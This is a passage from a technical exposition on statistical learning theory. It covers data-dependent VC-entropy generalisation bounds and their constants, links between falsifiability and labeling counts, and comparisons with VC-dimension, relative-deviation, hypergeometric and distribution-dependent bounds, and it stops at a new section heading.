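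### The logarithm of the average

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality involves the logarithm of an expected count, but the tail bounds concern the expected logarithm. In general the first can be far larger than the second. Step 5 limits the difference. Since T(S) is 2 to the power H(S), setting u = ln 2 makes exp(uH(S)) equal to T(S), and the inequality becomes

ln E[T(S)] ≤ v = E[ln T(S)] / ln 2

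So the natural logarithm of the expected count is at most the VC entropy in bits. Measured in the same units, the annealed entropy is at most 1.44 times the VC entropy, the relation that the previous section stated without proof. Doubling it to account for the ghost inputs gives a factor of 2.89, which Boucheron and colleagues round up to 3:

ln E[T(S, S′)] ≤ 3 E[ln T(S)]

### Assembling the bound

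The remaining risk is that the class happens to produce unusually few labelings on the sample drawn, which would make the computed bound too low. An unusually high count just makes the bound looser, so only the lower tail of the count matters.

Let m be the expected value of ln T(S). Using natural logarithms only makes the drops smaller, so ln T(S) is also self-bounding, and the lower tail bound applies with m in place of v. If m exceeds 2 ln T(S) + 2s, then ln T(S) is below its mean by more than m/2 + s. This has probability at most exp(−(m/2 + s)²/(2m)), which is at most exp(−s/2) because (m/2 + s)² is at least ms.

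Split the allowed failure probability into two halves. Spend delta/2 on the chance that the sample has an unusually low count, which sets s = 2 ln(2/delta). Then m is at most 2 ln T(S) + 4 ln(2/delta). Spend the other delta/2 on the chance that some classifier's gap exceeds the level in the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality. Except with probability delta, every classifier in the class then satisfies

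R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( 6 ln T(S) / n ) + sqrt( 12 ln(2/delta) / n ) + sqrt( ln(8/delta) / n )

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, which is what allows the terms to stand apart. Boucheron and colleagues merge the last two and state the result, their Theorem 4, as

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( 6 ln T(S) / n ) + 5 sqrt( ln(2/delta) / n )

Everything on the right depends only on the sample, the class and the choice of delta. The middle term accounts for choosing from a flexible class, and it is 0 for a single fixed classifier. It equals sqrt(4.16 H(S)/n), where H(S) is the empirical VC entropy, so it depends only on the number of bits per example. The confidence term is the same for every class and allows for both an unrepresentative training error and an unrepresentative count.

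The 6 is a product of three factors:

| Factor | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| 2 | The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality counts labelings of 2n inputs instead of n |
| 1.44 | The inequality uses the logarithm of the average count instead of the average logarithm |
| 2 | On an unlucky sample, ln T(S) may be only about half its mean |

The exact product is 5.77. The factor in the last row is chosen to allow for a sample whose ln T(S) is half its mean. Using two thirds instead would reduce the 6 to 4.5. With a slightly more careful estimate of the tail, the constant in the confidence term would still be below 5 at delta = 0.05.

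### Which constants are right?

The theorem appears with different constants in different sources. The 1999 working paper by Boucheron and colleagues quotes the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality without its leading 4. This gives a confidence term of (√12 + 1) · sqrt(ln(2/delta)/n), and they round √12 + 1, about 4.46, up to 5. Restoring the 4 changes ln(2/delta) to ln(8/delta) in one of the two terms, as in the longer formula above. At delta = 0.05, this raises the constant from 4.46 to 4.64. The constant stays below 5 for every delta up to 0.72, so the theorem as stated with 5 still holds at any confidence level used in practice.

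Balduzzi restates the theorem with the same 6 but, after conversion to natural logarithms, has a 1 where the working paper has a 5. With 1,000 examples and delta = 0.05, the confidence term is therefore 0.061 in Balduzzi's version and 0.304 in the working paper. Bartlett and colleagues use a more cautious form, which keeps the leading 4 and allows for ln T(S) falling to about a quarter of its mean.

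| Version | Multiple of ln T(S) under the root | Constant in the confidence term | Confidence term, n = 1,000, delta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boucheron and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 0.304 |
| Balduzzi | 6 | 1 | 0.061 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 12, plus ln 4 | 6.3 | 0.384 |

The proof above does not yield a constant of 1. Even without the leading 4, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality requires a confidence term of that size, which leaves no allowance for a sample with an unusually low count. Balduzzi's inequality may still be true. A proof through Rademacher complexity implies it whenever ln T(S) is at least about 1.2 times ln(2/delta), which at delta = 0.05 means a class with 76 or more labelings. For smaller counts that proof does not establish the inequality, and 5 is the constant to use.

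### Comparing several classes

The first section warned that an analyst who dislikes the result from one class and tries another on the same sample loses the guarantee. A data-dependent bound offers a partial remedy, provided that the analyst lists the classes in order before seeing the data. The list might start with thresholds, go on to intervals and then to unions of two intervals, and it may be infinite. Give the k-th class a share of delta proportional to 1/k². These shares have a finite sum, so the bound can hold for all the classes at once. Boucheron and colleagues obtain, for every class on the list simultaneously,

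R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( 6 ln T_k(S) / n ) + 6 sqrt( (ln(2/delta) + 2 ln k) / n )

where T_k(S) is the number of labelings that the k-th class produces. The analyst can fit a classifier in each class, compute the right-hand side for each, and keep the one with the lowest total. The guarantee still holds for the winner. The charge for a long list is modest: for the hundredth class, 2 ln k adds 9.2 to the 3.7 that ln(2/delta) contributes at delta = 0.05.

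This is a form of structural risk minimisation, Vapnik's method of adding a complexity penalty to the training error. Vapnik's penalties used the VC dimension, so they were the same for every sample, whereas this penalty depends on the training inputs. If the inputs are ratings with only four distinct values, for example, a rich class may produce few labelings, and the penalty will then be small.

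Bartlett and colleagues analysed how well such a rule performs, using their own more cautious constants. Take any class on the list. The expected true risk of the classifier that the rule selects exceeds the lowest true risk in that class by at most

sqrt( (12 E[ln T_k(S)] + ln 4) / n ) + 8.95 sqrt( ln k / n ) + 8.23 / √n

The guarantee holds for every class, including the one that gives the best compromise between a good classifier and a low count, and the analyst need not know which class that is. The last term is 0.082 at n = 10,000, so the guarantee is informative only for fairly large samples. The shatter coefficient may also be difficult to compute in practice.

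### What happens as the sample grows

The same comparison of entropies settled a question about the consistency of empirical risk minimisation. The method is consistent if, as n grows, the true risk of the classifier it selects approaches the lowest in the class. This can happen trivially, as when one classifier in the class is at least as good as all the others on every possible example. Vapnik therefore studied non-trivial consistency, which excludes such cases.

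For a given distribution, Vapnik's criterion for consistency was the condition for uniform convergence from the previous section, that the VC entropy per example tends to 0. For fast convergence the criterion was that the annealed entropy per example, log2 E[T(S)]/n, tends to 0. The link with speed is visible in the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality, which one can rewrite as

P( some h has R(h) − R_S(h) > t ) ≤ 4 exp( −n × ( t² − ln E[T(S, S′)]/n ) )

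If the annealed entropy per example tends to 0, then for any fixed t > 0 the inner bracket eventually exceeds t²/2. From then on, the probability of a misleading sample falls exponentially with n.

The annealed entropy is never smaller than the VC entropy, so the condition for fast convergence implies the condition for consistency. Vapnik's 1995 book left open whether the converse holds. The VC entropy per example could tend to 0 while rare samples with very large counts kept the annealed entropy per example from doing so. Boucheron and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the annealed entropy is at most 1.44 times the VC entropy, so if the VC entropy per example tends to 0, the annealed entropy per example does too. Empirical risk minimisation therefore converges fast whenever it is non-trivially consistent.

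In an example from the end of the previous section, the class contains all classifiers, about half the inputs equal 0, and the rest are all different. The VC entropy per example then tends to one half. Each new example has probability one half of doubling the number of labelings, so the expected number grows by a factor of 1.5 per example and the annealed entropy per example tends to log2 1.5, or about 0.585. Neither ratio tends to zero, and learning does fail, because the classifier from the first section that is right only on the training inputs has a true risk of one half here.

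If new inputs appear with probability p instead of one half, the ratios tend to p and log2(1 + p). For p = 0.01 the second is 1.436 times the first, and this multiple approaches 1/ln 2, about 1.44, as p approaches 0. So no constant smaller than 1/ln 2 works for every class and every distribution.

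## Does a low count mean that a model is more falsifiable?

The bound on the gap between training error and true risk is smallest for classes that produce few labelings of the sample. Balduzzi connects this to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. Popper's example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted that starlight would bend by a specific amount as it passed the sun. Any other amount would have counted against the theory. A class that produces few labelings also rules out most of the possible labelings of the sample, so Balduzzi treats the count as a measure of falsifiability.

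### Fitting as a measurement

Balduzzi starts from measuring instruments. A thermometer reading of 15°C shows that the air is in one of the states that produce that reading, and the fewer such states there are, the more the reading reveals. For an instrument with finitely many possible states to measure, the "effective information" of a reading is

ei = log2(number of possible states) − log2(number of states that produce the reading)

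If 9 of 144 possible states produce a certain reading, that reading gives log2 144 − log2 9 = 4 bits of information. A reading that every state produces gives 0 bits.

In learning, the instrument is empirical risk minimisation. The unknown state is the rule that assigns the correct labels, and the reading is the lowest training error that any classifier in the class achieves. Balduzzi's identity concerns a reading of 0, which is a perfect fit:

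ei = n − H(S)

The proof is a count. Suppose there are m possible inputs in all, and the sample contains n of them, all different.

1. A rule gives each of the m inputs a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^m possible rules.
2. The class fits a rule perfectly if the rule's labels on the sample are among the T(S) labelings that the class produces.
3. Labels outside the sample make no difference to the fit, so each of those labelings belongs to 2^(m−n) rules. In total, T(S) × 2^(m−n) rules give a reading of 0.
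4. Taking logarithms, the effective information is m − (H(S) + m − n), which is n − H(S).

The inputs must all be different from one another. The earlier sample of ten random digits contained only seven different digits, and intervals had an entropy of 4.86 bits on it. A perfect fit therefore gives 7 − 4.86 = 2.14 bits, not 10 − 4.86 = 5.14. The three-bit difference comes from strings that give the same digit two different labels, which no rule can do.

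### What "number of hypotheses falsified" means

Lines in a plane produce 92 of the 1,024 labelings of ten points in general position, so they exclude 932. The information from a perfect fit is log2 1,024 − log2 92 = 10 − 6.52 = 3.48 bits. Balduzzi calls this the number of hypotheses falsified, "counted in bits", but it is the logarithm of the ratio 1,024/92, not the number of excluded labelings or the logarithm of that number, which is 9.86. A perfect fit narrows the possible labelings by a factor of about 11. If someone labeled the ten points by tossing a fair coin, a line could separate the two labels only 9% of the time.

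Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, instead defines "surprise" as the literal fraction of labelings that the class excludes, 1 − T(S)/2^n, which is 91% for lines on ten points.

| Class, on ten points | Labelings produced | Labelings excluded | Share excluded | n − H(S), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, label 1 above the cut-off | 11 | 1,013 | 98.9% | 6.54 |
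| Thresholds, label 1 on either side | 20 | 1,004 | 98.0% | 5.68 |
| Intervals | 56 | 968 | 94.5% | 4.19 |
| Lines in a plane | 92 | 932 | 91.0% | 3.48 |
| Circles | 260 | 764 | 74.6% | 1.98 |
| Conics | 764 | 260 | 25.4% | 0.42 |
| All classifiers | 1,024 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The two measures rank the classes identically, but excluding a high share of labelings is much weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Dale gives the example of a class whose classifiers label every even number 0 and may label odd numbers in any way. On 20 different numbers, half of them even, this class produces 1,024 of about a million labelings and so excludes 99.9%, a share that approaches 100% as such samples grow. Yet the class can fit any labels on the odd numbers, so a perfect fit on some of them is no evidence about the rest. This problem is visible in the entropy, which stays at half a bit per example however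 large the sample.

### The bound in terms of what a class excludes

For a sample of different inputs, replacing H(S) with n − ei in the bound gives

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( 4.16 × (1 − ei/n) ) + 5 sqrt( ln(2/delta) / n )

The guarantee depends on the information per example. For 1,000 points in a plane, with no three on a line, lines can produce 999,002 labelings. A perfect fit then gives 980 of a possible 1,000 bits of information, and the middle term of the bound is 0.29. For ten points, the middle term is 1.65, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

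If a class can produce every labeling, ei is 0 and the middle term is 2.04. Balduzzi concludes that a theory that "explains everything" gets no guarantee, however well it fits. Yet large neural networks often exclude no labeling of their training inputs and still predict well. At the other extreme, a class with a single classifier excludes all labelings but one, and that classifier may still be wrong about every example, because falsifiability in this sense limits only the gap between training error and true risk.

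When the fit is imperfect, the bound still holds, but ei is then the information that a perfect fit would have given. The substitution never changes the bound's value. It reinterprets a theorem that others had already proved, and the theorem's assumptions still apply.

Balduzzi also derives a result about description length. In an optimal binary code, an outcome with probability p has a codeword of −log2 p bits. Suppose we know only that the class fits the true rule perfectly on S, and we treat all rules with that property as equally likely. Specifying the true rule then takes

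H(S) + (m − n) bits

With lines as the class and ten points sampled from a possible 100, the total is 6.52 + 90 = 96.52 bits, 3.48 fewer than the original 100. Balduzzi suggests a connection with minimum message length, an approach to inference that favours the hypothesis with the shortest total description of itself and the data.

After the fit, specifying the labels of the unsampled points still takes 90 bits, one for each point, just as it did before. A perfect fit therefore gives no information about those labels on its own. To draw conclusions about new data, we must also assume that new examples follow the same distribution as the sample.

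### Popper's dimension and the VC dimension

Popper's own measure of falsifiability gives a theory dimension d if no set of d observations can falsify it but some set of d + 1 can. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, compare this with the VC dimension, which is similar. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that a class can shatter, whereas Popper's dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that the class cannot shatter.

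For lines in a plane, the VC dimension is 3, but Popper's dimension is 2 because no line separates the middle one of three aligned points from the outer two. Adding coordinates raises the VC dimension of flat boundaries but leaves Popper's at 2. Corfield and colleagues give the example of a claim that a flat boundary separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. The class of such boundaries has VC dimension 4. Suppose a researcher finds a woman who measures 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm, a man who measures 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, and a woman who measures 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The three points lie on one line with the man in the middle, so the claim is false.

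Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, describe shattering in Popper's terms. If a class shatters a set of points, no labels on those points could falsify the claim that some rule in the class fits them. They consider the VC dimension more important than the Popper dimension, and Dale's even-number class supports their view. A single even number with label 1 would falsify the class, so its Popper dimension is 0, the lowest possible. But its VC dimension is infinite, so no sample size guarantees a small gap for every distribution.

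Popper also equated falsifiability with having few adjustable parameters and described sine curves as simple. The one-parameter sine waves in the first section show that this was a mistake. Corfield and colleagues consider a more charitable reading of Popper's dimension, in which he was interested in a different activity. A bold scientist looks for the observation most likely to refute a theory, whereas statistical learning theory deals with data that the learner did not choose.

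The count on the sample, T(S), fits the idea of falsifiability more closely than Popper's dimension or the VC dimension. Lines produce six of the eight labelings of three collinear points, so a perfect fit there gives 0.42 bits. They produce all eight labelings of a triangle's corners, so a perfect fit there gives zero bits. Popper's dimension reflects the arrangement of points that makes the class easiest to falsify, and the VC dimension reflects the one that makes it hardest, whereas T(S) depends on the arrangement that the researcher observed. T(S) also distinguishes classes that have the same VC dimension, such as intervals and two-sided thresholds.

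Vapnik also connected falsifiability to entropy. Veganzones's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, present Vapnik's "theory of non-falsifiability", in which empirical risk minimisation is non-falsifiable when uniform convergence fails. In the extreme case, the VC entropy reaches its maximum of n bits, so the class shatters almost every sample of n points and almost no data could contradict it.

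Using the count also removes a conflict that Corfield and colleagues noticed. For Popper, widening a theory's domain makes it more falsifiable, because it could fail in more places. The VC dimension can only rise or stay the same when the domain grows, which suggests the opposite. Corfield and colleagues remark that the conflict is less clear-cut for VC entropy, because the effect of a larger domain then depends on the distribution. The sample count is consistent with Popper's view, because each new input adds 1 to n and at most 1 bit to H(S), so the information from a perfect fit never falls.

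### What Popper's account does not assume

The guarantee requires independent examples from one distribution, and a scientist who seeks out difficult cases breaks that requirement. But choosing the inputs can make testing faster. With Dale's even-number class, a scientist who can choose them can test the class immediately by checking an even number, while one who only receives data might see nothing but odd numbers for an arbitrarily long time. Similarly, if a researcher deliberately picks ten points along one line in the plane, lines can label them in only 20 ways, and the information from a perfect fit rises from 3.48 to 5.68 bits. However, the ghost-sample proof no longer applies, and the fit may be little evidence about points elsewhere.

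In *Falsifiable =⇒ Learnable*, Balduzzi examines what can be guaranteed without independent sampling. In sequential prediction, an adversary may choose each example after seeing the learner's earlier moves. If the class is falsifiable under a suitably adapted measure, some strategy will still predict almost as well, on average, as the best classifier in the class chosen in hindsight. However, that classifier may itself predict poorly, and the bound computed from the observed sample no longer holds. Balduzzi accepts that this formulation of falsifiability does not exactly match Popper's.

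The disagreement over confirmation is larger. Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory more probable and, as Corfield and colleagues point out, never said how far to trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. They suggest that statistical learning theory could have filled this gap with a bound on the theory's error rate, which is not a probability that the theory is true. The bound assumes independent sampling from a fixed distribution, which Popper did not assume. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* calls this a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, so the bound cannot by itself settle whether past observations justify predictions.

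The class must also be fixed before anyone sees the labels. Suppose a researcher looks at ten labeled points and then proposes a class containing one classifier that matches them all. The class produces one labeling, n − H(S) is 10 bits and the fit is perfect, yet the researcher could have done the same with any labels. Scientists, as Popper describes them, routinely propose theories to suit past observations and replace the ones that fail. The theorem covers a replacement only if it is tested on a new independent sample, or if the researcher listed it in advance and loosened the bound to account for comparing several classes.

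Finally, n − H(S) gives every excluded labeling the same weight. *Information, learning and falsification* (Balduzzi, 2011) argues that any other weights would add information that does not belong to the system. That is reasonable for describing an instrument but less so for judging a scientific theory. Suppose ten patients receive increasing doses of a drug, and a theory predicts that everyone above some dose responds. The theory excludes 1,013 labelings, but in most of these the response switches on and off repeatedly as the dose rises, which hardly anyone would expect. Excluding a response at middle doses only seems much riskier, because a rival theory might predict it, but n − H(S) gives both kinds of exclusion the same weight.

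Equal weighting also ignores how many errors the class makes on the labelings it excludes. Suppose one class can label ten inputs either all 0 or all 1, while another must label the first nine 0 but can label the tenth 0 or 1. Each class produces two labelings, so a perfect fit gives 9 bits for either. If the labels come from coin tosses, the best classifier in the first class errs on 37.7% of the inputs on average, and the best in the second errs on 45%. Balduzzi's second measure of falsifiability uses this average error, so the second class is more falsifiable by that measure. The Rademacher complexity is 1 minus twice the average error, which is 0.25 for the first class and 0.10 for the second.

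## When is the bound tighter than one based on VC dimension?

The empirical-entropy bound and the VC-dimension bound are both uniform convergence bounds, but only the empirical-entropy bound changes with the sample.

Both start from the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality. The distribution-free bound replaces the expected number of labelings of 2n inputs with the growth function:

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (ln G(2n) + ln(4/delta)) / n )

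The empirical bound has larger constants because it estimates the number of labellings from the sample. In the theorem of Boucheron and colleagues, 6 ln T(S) replaces ln G(2n), and the confidence term grows to 5 sqrt(ln(2/delta)/n). 6 ln T(S) can easily exceed ln G(2n), even though T(S) never exceeds G(2n).

### Two worked cases

Take thresholds on n = 1,000 distinct numbers, with delta = 0.05. They produce 1,001 labelings, and ln 1,001 = 6.91.

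- The empirical bound on the gap is sqrt(6 × 6.91/1,000) + 5 sqrt(3.69/1,000) = 0.204 + 0.304, or about 0.51.
- For the distribution-free bound, G(2,000) = 2,001, whose logarithm is 7.60, and ln(4/0.05) = 4.38. The gap is at most sqrt(11.98/1,000), or about 0.11.

For threshold classifiers on a sample of distinct numbers, the empirical bound is almost five times as large as the distribution-free bound. Such a sample already allows the maximum number of labellings, so using the data can't tighten the bound. The empirical bound's confidence term alone is nearly three times as large as the entire distribution-free bound.

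Now take linear classifiers through the origin in 500 dimensions, and n = 10,000 inputs that lie in general position within a 5-dimensional subspace.

- By the counting formula, T(S) = L(10,000, 5), whose logarithm is 34.4. The empirical bound is sqrt(6 × 34.4/10,000) + 5 sqrt(3.69/10,000) = 0.144 + 0.096, or about 0.24.
- The VC dimension is 500, so ln G(20,000) is at most 500 × ln(2e × 10,000/500) = 2,344. The distribution-free bound is sqrt(2,349/10,000), or about 0.48.

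Here the empirical bound is half the size of the distribution-free bound. But an analyst who knew about the subspace before drawing the sample could treat the class as 5-dimensional, and the distribution-free bound would then be 0.064. The empirical bound is therefore useful when the data have structure that the analyst didn't know about in advance.

Small measurement errors would make the empirical bound looser than the distribution-free one. They would raise ln T(S) from 34 to about 1,979 and the empirical bound from 0.24 to 1.19, which is vacuous, while the distribution-free bound would stay at 0.48.

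### How few labelings are few enough?

Boucheron and colleagues describe their learning results as illustrations of a concentration inequality and not necessarily optimal. One loss is easy to recover. Their theorem splits one square root into several, and keeping everything under a single root gives

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + sqrt( (6 ln T(S) + 12 ln(2/delta) + ln(8/delta)) / n )

This lowers the two empirical figures from 0.51 to 0.30 and from 0.24 to 0.16. It also makes the comparison simple, because both bounds are now the square root of something divided by n. At delta = 0.05 the empirical bound is smaller exactly when

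ln G(2n) > 6 ln T(S) + 45

The sample size matters only through the two counts. Since G(2n) is at most G(n) squared, the condition requires the sample's entropy, ln T(S), to be less than a third of ln G(n), the largest entropy possible for a sample of that size.

Because of the 45, no class with a VC dimension below 7 can satisfy the condition at n = 1,000, even on a sample where all its classifiers agree. This rules out thresholds, intervals, lines, circles and conics. For the 10,000 inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace, the empirical bound is tighter when the linear class has about 36 or more dimensions.

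The bound's advantage is clearest when the VC dimension is infinite. Suppose the class contains all classifiers, and 10,000 records turn out to contain only ten different inputs. Then T(S) is 2^10 = 1,024.

| Class and sample, delta = 0.05 | ln T(S) | ln G(2n), at most | Empirical bound, as published | Empirical bound, single root | Distribution-free bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, 1,000 distinct numbers | 6.9 | 7.6 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
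| Linear, 500 dimensions, 10,000 inputs in a 5-dimensional subspace | 34.4 | 2,344 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| The same with measurement errors | 1,979 | 2,344 | 1.19 | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| All classifiers, 10,000 inputs with ten distinct values | 6.9 | 13,863 | 0.16 | 0.10 | above 1 |

With 10,000 records, the published bound for the class of all classifiers is below 0.5 when there are at most 392 distinct inputs.

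### Low training error

The bounds so far add the same allowance to every classifier's observed error rate, whether that rate is 1% or 40%. This allowance is larger than necessary for accurate classifiers, because their error rates vary less from sample to sample. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation of the observed error rate is 1.6 percentage points if the true risk is 50%, but 0.3 points if it is 1%.

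Relative-deviation bounds take advantage of this by dividing the gap by the square root of the true risk. Vapnik introduced them, and Martin Anthony and John Shawe-Taylor sharpened the inequality in 1993:

P( some h has R(h) − R_S(h) > t sqrt(R(h)) ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nt²/4)

Write E for (ln G(2n) + ln(4/delta))/n, the quantity under the root in the plain distribution-free bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to delta gives t = 2 sqrt(E), so R(h) − R_S(h) is at most 2 sqrt(E × R(h)). Solving this quadratic inequality for R(h) gives

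R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2E × ( 1 + sqrt(1 + R_S(h)/E) )

With no training errors, this bound reduces to R(h) ≤ 4E. The plain bound gives sqrt(E), which shrinks much more slowly as n grows. For thresholds with n = 1,000, E is 0.012, so a classifier with no training errors has a true risk of at most 0.048, compared with 0.11 under the plain bound.

The relative form is not always better, because its allowance, 2 sqrt(E × R(h)), is below sqrt(E) only when the true risk R(h) is under one quarter. In the threshold example, it gives the smaller bound when the training error is below about 14%. With no training errors, the relative bound is 4E, which is below sqrt(E) only if E is less than 1/16. For the 500-dimensional linear class, E is 0.235, so this bound is 0.94, which is too large to be useful.

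The same idea improves the empirical bound. In *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis Bounds*, Catoni quotes Vapnik's relative bound with the expected number of labelings in place of G(2n). The estimate from the sample can therefore replace G(2n) in the relative bound too, which gives E = (6 ln T(S) + 12 ln(2/delta) + ln(8/delta))/n. For the inputs in the 5-dimensional subspace, E falls to 0.026, and a linear classifier with no training errors has a true risk of at most 0.10.

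*Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) traces the leading 4 in the inequality to the ghost sample. The proof requires a classifier's error rate on the ghost sample to be at least its true risk reasonably often. A binomial count with mean above 1 is at least as large as its mean with probability above one quarter, and the 4 is the reciprocal of that quarter. Textbooks and papers had relied on this fact for years, but Cortes and colleagues knew of no full proof in the machine-learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri supplied one.

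Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, avoids the binomial step altogether and cuts the 4 to 3/2. The gain is small, since the factor appears only inside a logarithm: for thresholds, 0.048 becomes 0.044. Portier's separate bound for classifiers with no training errors makes a much larger difference. With probability at least 1 − delta, every such classifier satisfies

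R(h) ≤ log2( G(2n)/delta ) / n

For thresholds this gives 0.015, and for the 500-dimensional linear class 0.34.

These bounds still contain a logarithm of n because they cover every classifier that fits the sample. A particular learning algorithm can avoid the logarithm. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) credits Steve Hanneke with an algorithm, published in 2016, whose true risk is of order (d + ln(1/delta))/n whenever some classifier in the class is perfect.

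### Larger ghost samples

The ghost sample is imaginary, so it need not have n examples like the training sample. If it is k times as large, its error rate is a more accurate estimate of the true risk, but the proof must then count labelings of (k + 1)n inputs. The larger count usually loosens the bound only slightly, because it enters through its logarithm.

Catoni worked this out for any whole number k, along with a second improvement. The variance of an error count depends on R(1 − R), which is smaller than the R in the relative-deviation bound. In Catoni's running example, n = 1,000, the VC dimension is 10, delta is 0.01 and the training error is 20%:

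| Bound on the true risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Vapnik's relative-deviation bound | 0.610 |
| Larger ghost sample (k = 9), old variance term | 0.516 |
| Ghost sample of size n, better variance term | 0.460 |
| Both improvements (k = 19) | 0.426 |
| Catoni's tightest version | 0.421 |

Random guessing has a true risk of 0.5, so the improvements turn an uninformative bound into an informative one. But they look larger than they are because they start from the relative form, which is the wrong choice at this training error. The plain distribution-free bound already gives 0.463.

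Catoni also gives two figures, 0.5098 for k = 1 and 0.4872 for k = 4, that instead bound the error rate on a particular second sample whose inputs are available but whose labels are not. This is called the transductive setting. An example is a hospital with 10,000 diagnosed scans and 10,000 undiagnosed ones.

In that setting the second sample is real, so the analyst can count labelings of the combined inputs directly and need not estimate anything. Let D be the logarithm of that count plus ln(1/delta). With probability at least 1 − delta, every classifier's error rate on the second sample exceeds its training error r by at most

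D/n + sqrt( 2D(1 + 1/k)r/n + D²/n² )

Suppose the hospital's 20,000 inputs all lie in a 5-dimensional subspace of the 500-dimensional input space. Then D is 40.1 at delta = 0.05, and a linear classifier with 10% training error misclassifies at most 14.4% of the undiagnosed scans. The published empirical bound would allow a true risk of 34%. Much of the disadvantage of counting labellings on the sample therefore comes from having to estimate the count for unseen inputs. Measurement errors remain a problem because they also raise the count over all 20,000 inputs.

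### Inverting the hypergeometric tail

Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, remove another approximation. Once the training and ghost examples are pooled and shuffled, the number of a classifier's errors that land in the training sample follows a hypergeometric distribution. Earlier proofs bounded the tail of this distribution with an inequality such as Hoeffding's, but Leboeuf and colleagues calculate it exactly.

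Thresholds with n = 1,000, no training errors and a ghost sample of 6,000 show how it works:

1. The class produces at most 7,001 labelings of the 7,000 pooled inputs. The union bound over these labelings, together with the factor of 4, leaves each one a failure probability of 0.05/(4 × 7,001), or about 1 in 560,000.
2. If a classifier errs on 86 of the 7,000 examples, the chance that all 86 land in the ghost sample is below that limit. For 85 errors, the chance is above it.
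3. The bound therefore allows at most 85 errors among the 6,000 ghost examples, and the true risk is at most 85/6,000, or 1.4%.

Leboeuf and colleagues compared bounds for n = 2,000, delta = 0.05 and a VC dimension of 50, which they consider about right for a medium-sized decision tree. For a classifier with no training errors, the hypergeometric bound is 0.165, Catoni's is 0.300, the plain distribution-free bound is 0.370 and the relative-deviation bound is 0.547. In the published empirical bound, the confidence term alone is 0.215 at this sample size, so that bound would be looser than the hypergeometric one even if the class produced only one labeling of the sample.

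The hypergeometric bound also becomes informative with fewer examples. With no training errors, it falls below 0.5 at about 400 examples, while Catoni's does so at about 750. With a training error of 10%, the figures are about 565 and 1,260.

The best ghost sample was typically about four times the size of the training sample when the training error was below 10%, but in some cases almost 100 times. Across 880 combinations of settings, choosing the best size lowered the bound by 8% to 10% compared with a ghost sample of size n. The analyst must choose the size before seeing how many errors the classifier makes.

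These refinements keep the logarithm of n, although the order Alon and colleagues give for the worst-case gap does not include it. The proofs that remove the logarithm use chaining, which approximates the class by a series of finite sets, each finer than the last. Chaining introduces large constants, and Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one such bound becomes tighter than the plain distribution-free bound only when n reaches about 10^335 times the VC dimension.

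For the two cases at the start of this section, the bounds on the true risk of a classifier with no training errors are as follows.

| Bound, delta = 0.05 | Thresholds, n = 1,000 | Linear, 500 dimensions, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distribution-free | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Relative-deviation | 0.048 | 0.94 |
| Portier, no training errors | 0.015 | 0.34 |
| Hypergeometric | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| Empirical, as published | 0.51 | 0.24 |
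| Empirical, relative form | 0.36 | 0.10 |

In the linear case, the hypergeometric bound is almost as tight as the published empirical bound, even though it doesn't use the fact that the inputs lie in a subspace. With the relative form, the empirical count again gives a clearly tighter bound. For thresholds, no version of the empirical bound comes close to the hypergeometric bound.

### Using knowledge of the distribution

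A bound can also use what the analyst knows beforehand about the distribution. *Distribution-Dependent Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds* (Vayatis and Azencott, 1999) concentrates on the exponent. It lists distribution-free bounds of the form "count × exp(−c × nt²)", in which c rose from 1/8 in the original 1971 inequality to 2 in several later ones. Hoeffding's inequality has the same 2 for a single classifier, so no distribution-free bound can have a larger c. However, a bound with c = 2 can have a very large count term, which in Kenneth Alexander's 1984 bound is nt² raised to the power 2,048d.

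For a restricted family of distributions, c can exceed 2. Let p be the true risk closest to one half among all classifiers in the class and all distributions in the family. Vayatis and Azencott replace 2t² with the exact exponent for independent errors that each occur with probability p. If p is 0.1, the exponent is at least 2.75t², which makes the gap about 15% smaller in large samples. If p is 0.01, the exponent is at least 4.69t² and the gap is about 35% smaller.

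The condition is hard to meet, because a single classifier with a true risk near one half removes the gain, and most rich classes contain one. The theorem also leaves some constants unspecified, so it gives the rate at which the gap shrinks but not a numerical bound for a given sample.

*Uniform concentration bounds for frequencies of rare events* (Lhaut, Sabourin and Segers, 2021) gives explicit constants for a related case. Suppose the classifiers can err only inside a region that has a small probability p, such as the most extreme 0.1% of inputs. Only about np training examples fall in that region, so the proof counts labelings of about 2np inputs instead of 2n. For thresholds with p = 0.001, n = 100,000 and delta = 0.01, the paper's best formula limits the gap to 0.0009, compared with 0.0012 from a relative-deviation bound. No classifier in this class can have a true risk above 0.001,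 so the 0.0012 bound is vacuous and the 0.0009 bound is barely informative.

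## Can the count be computed, and what can stand in for it?

The empirical bounds all require T(S) or an upper limit on it. Finding one is easy for some classes and infeasible for others.

### Counting exactly

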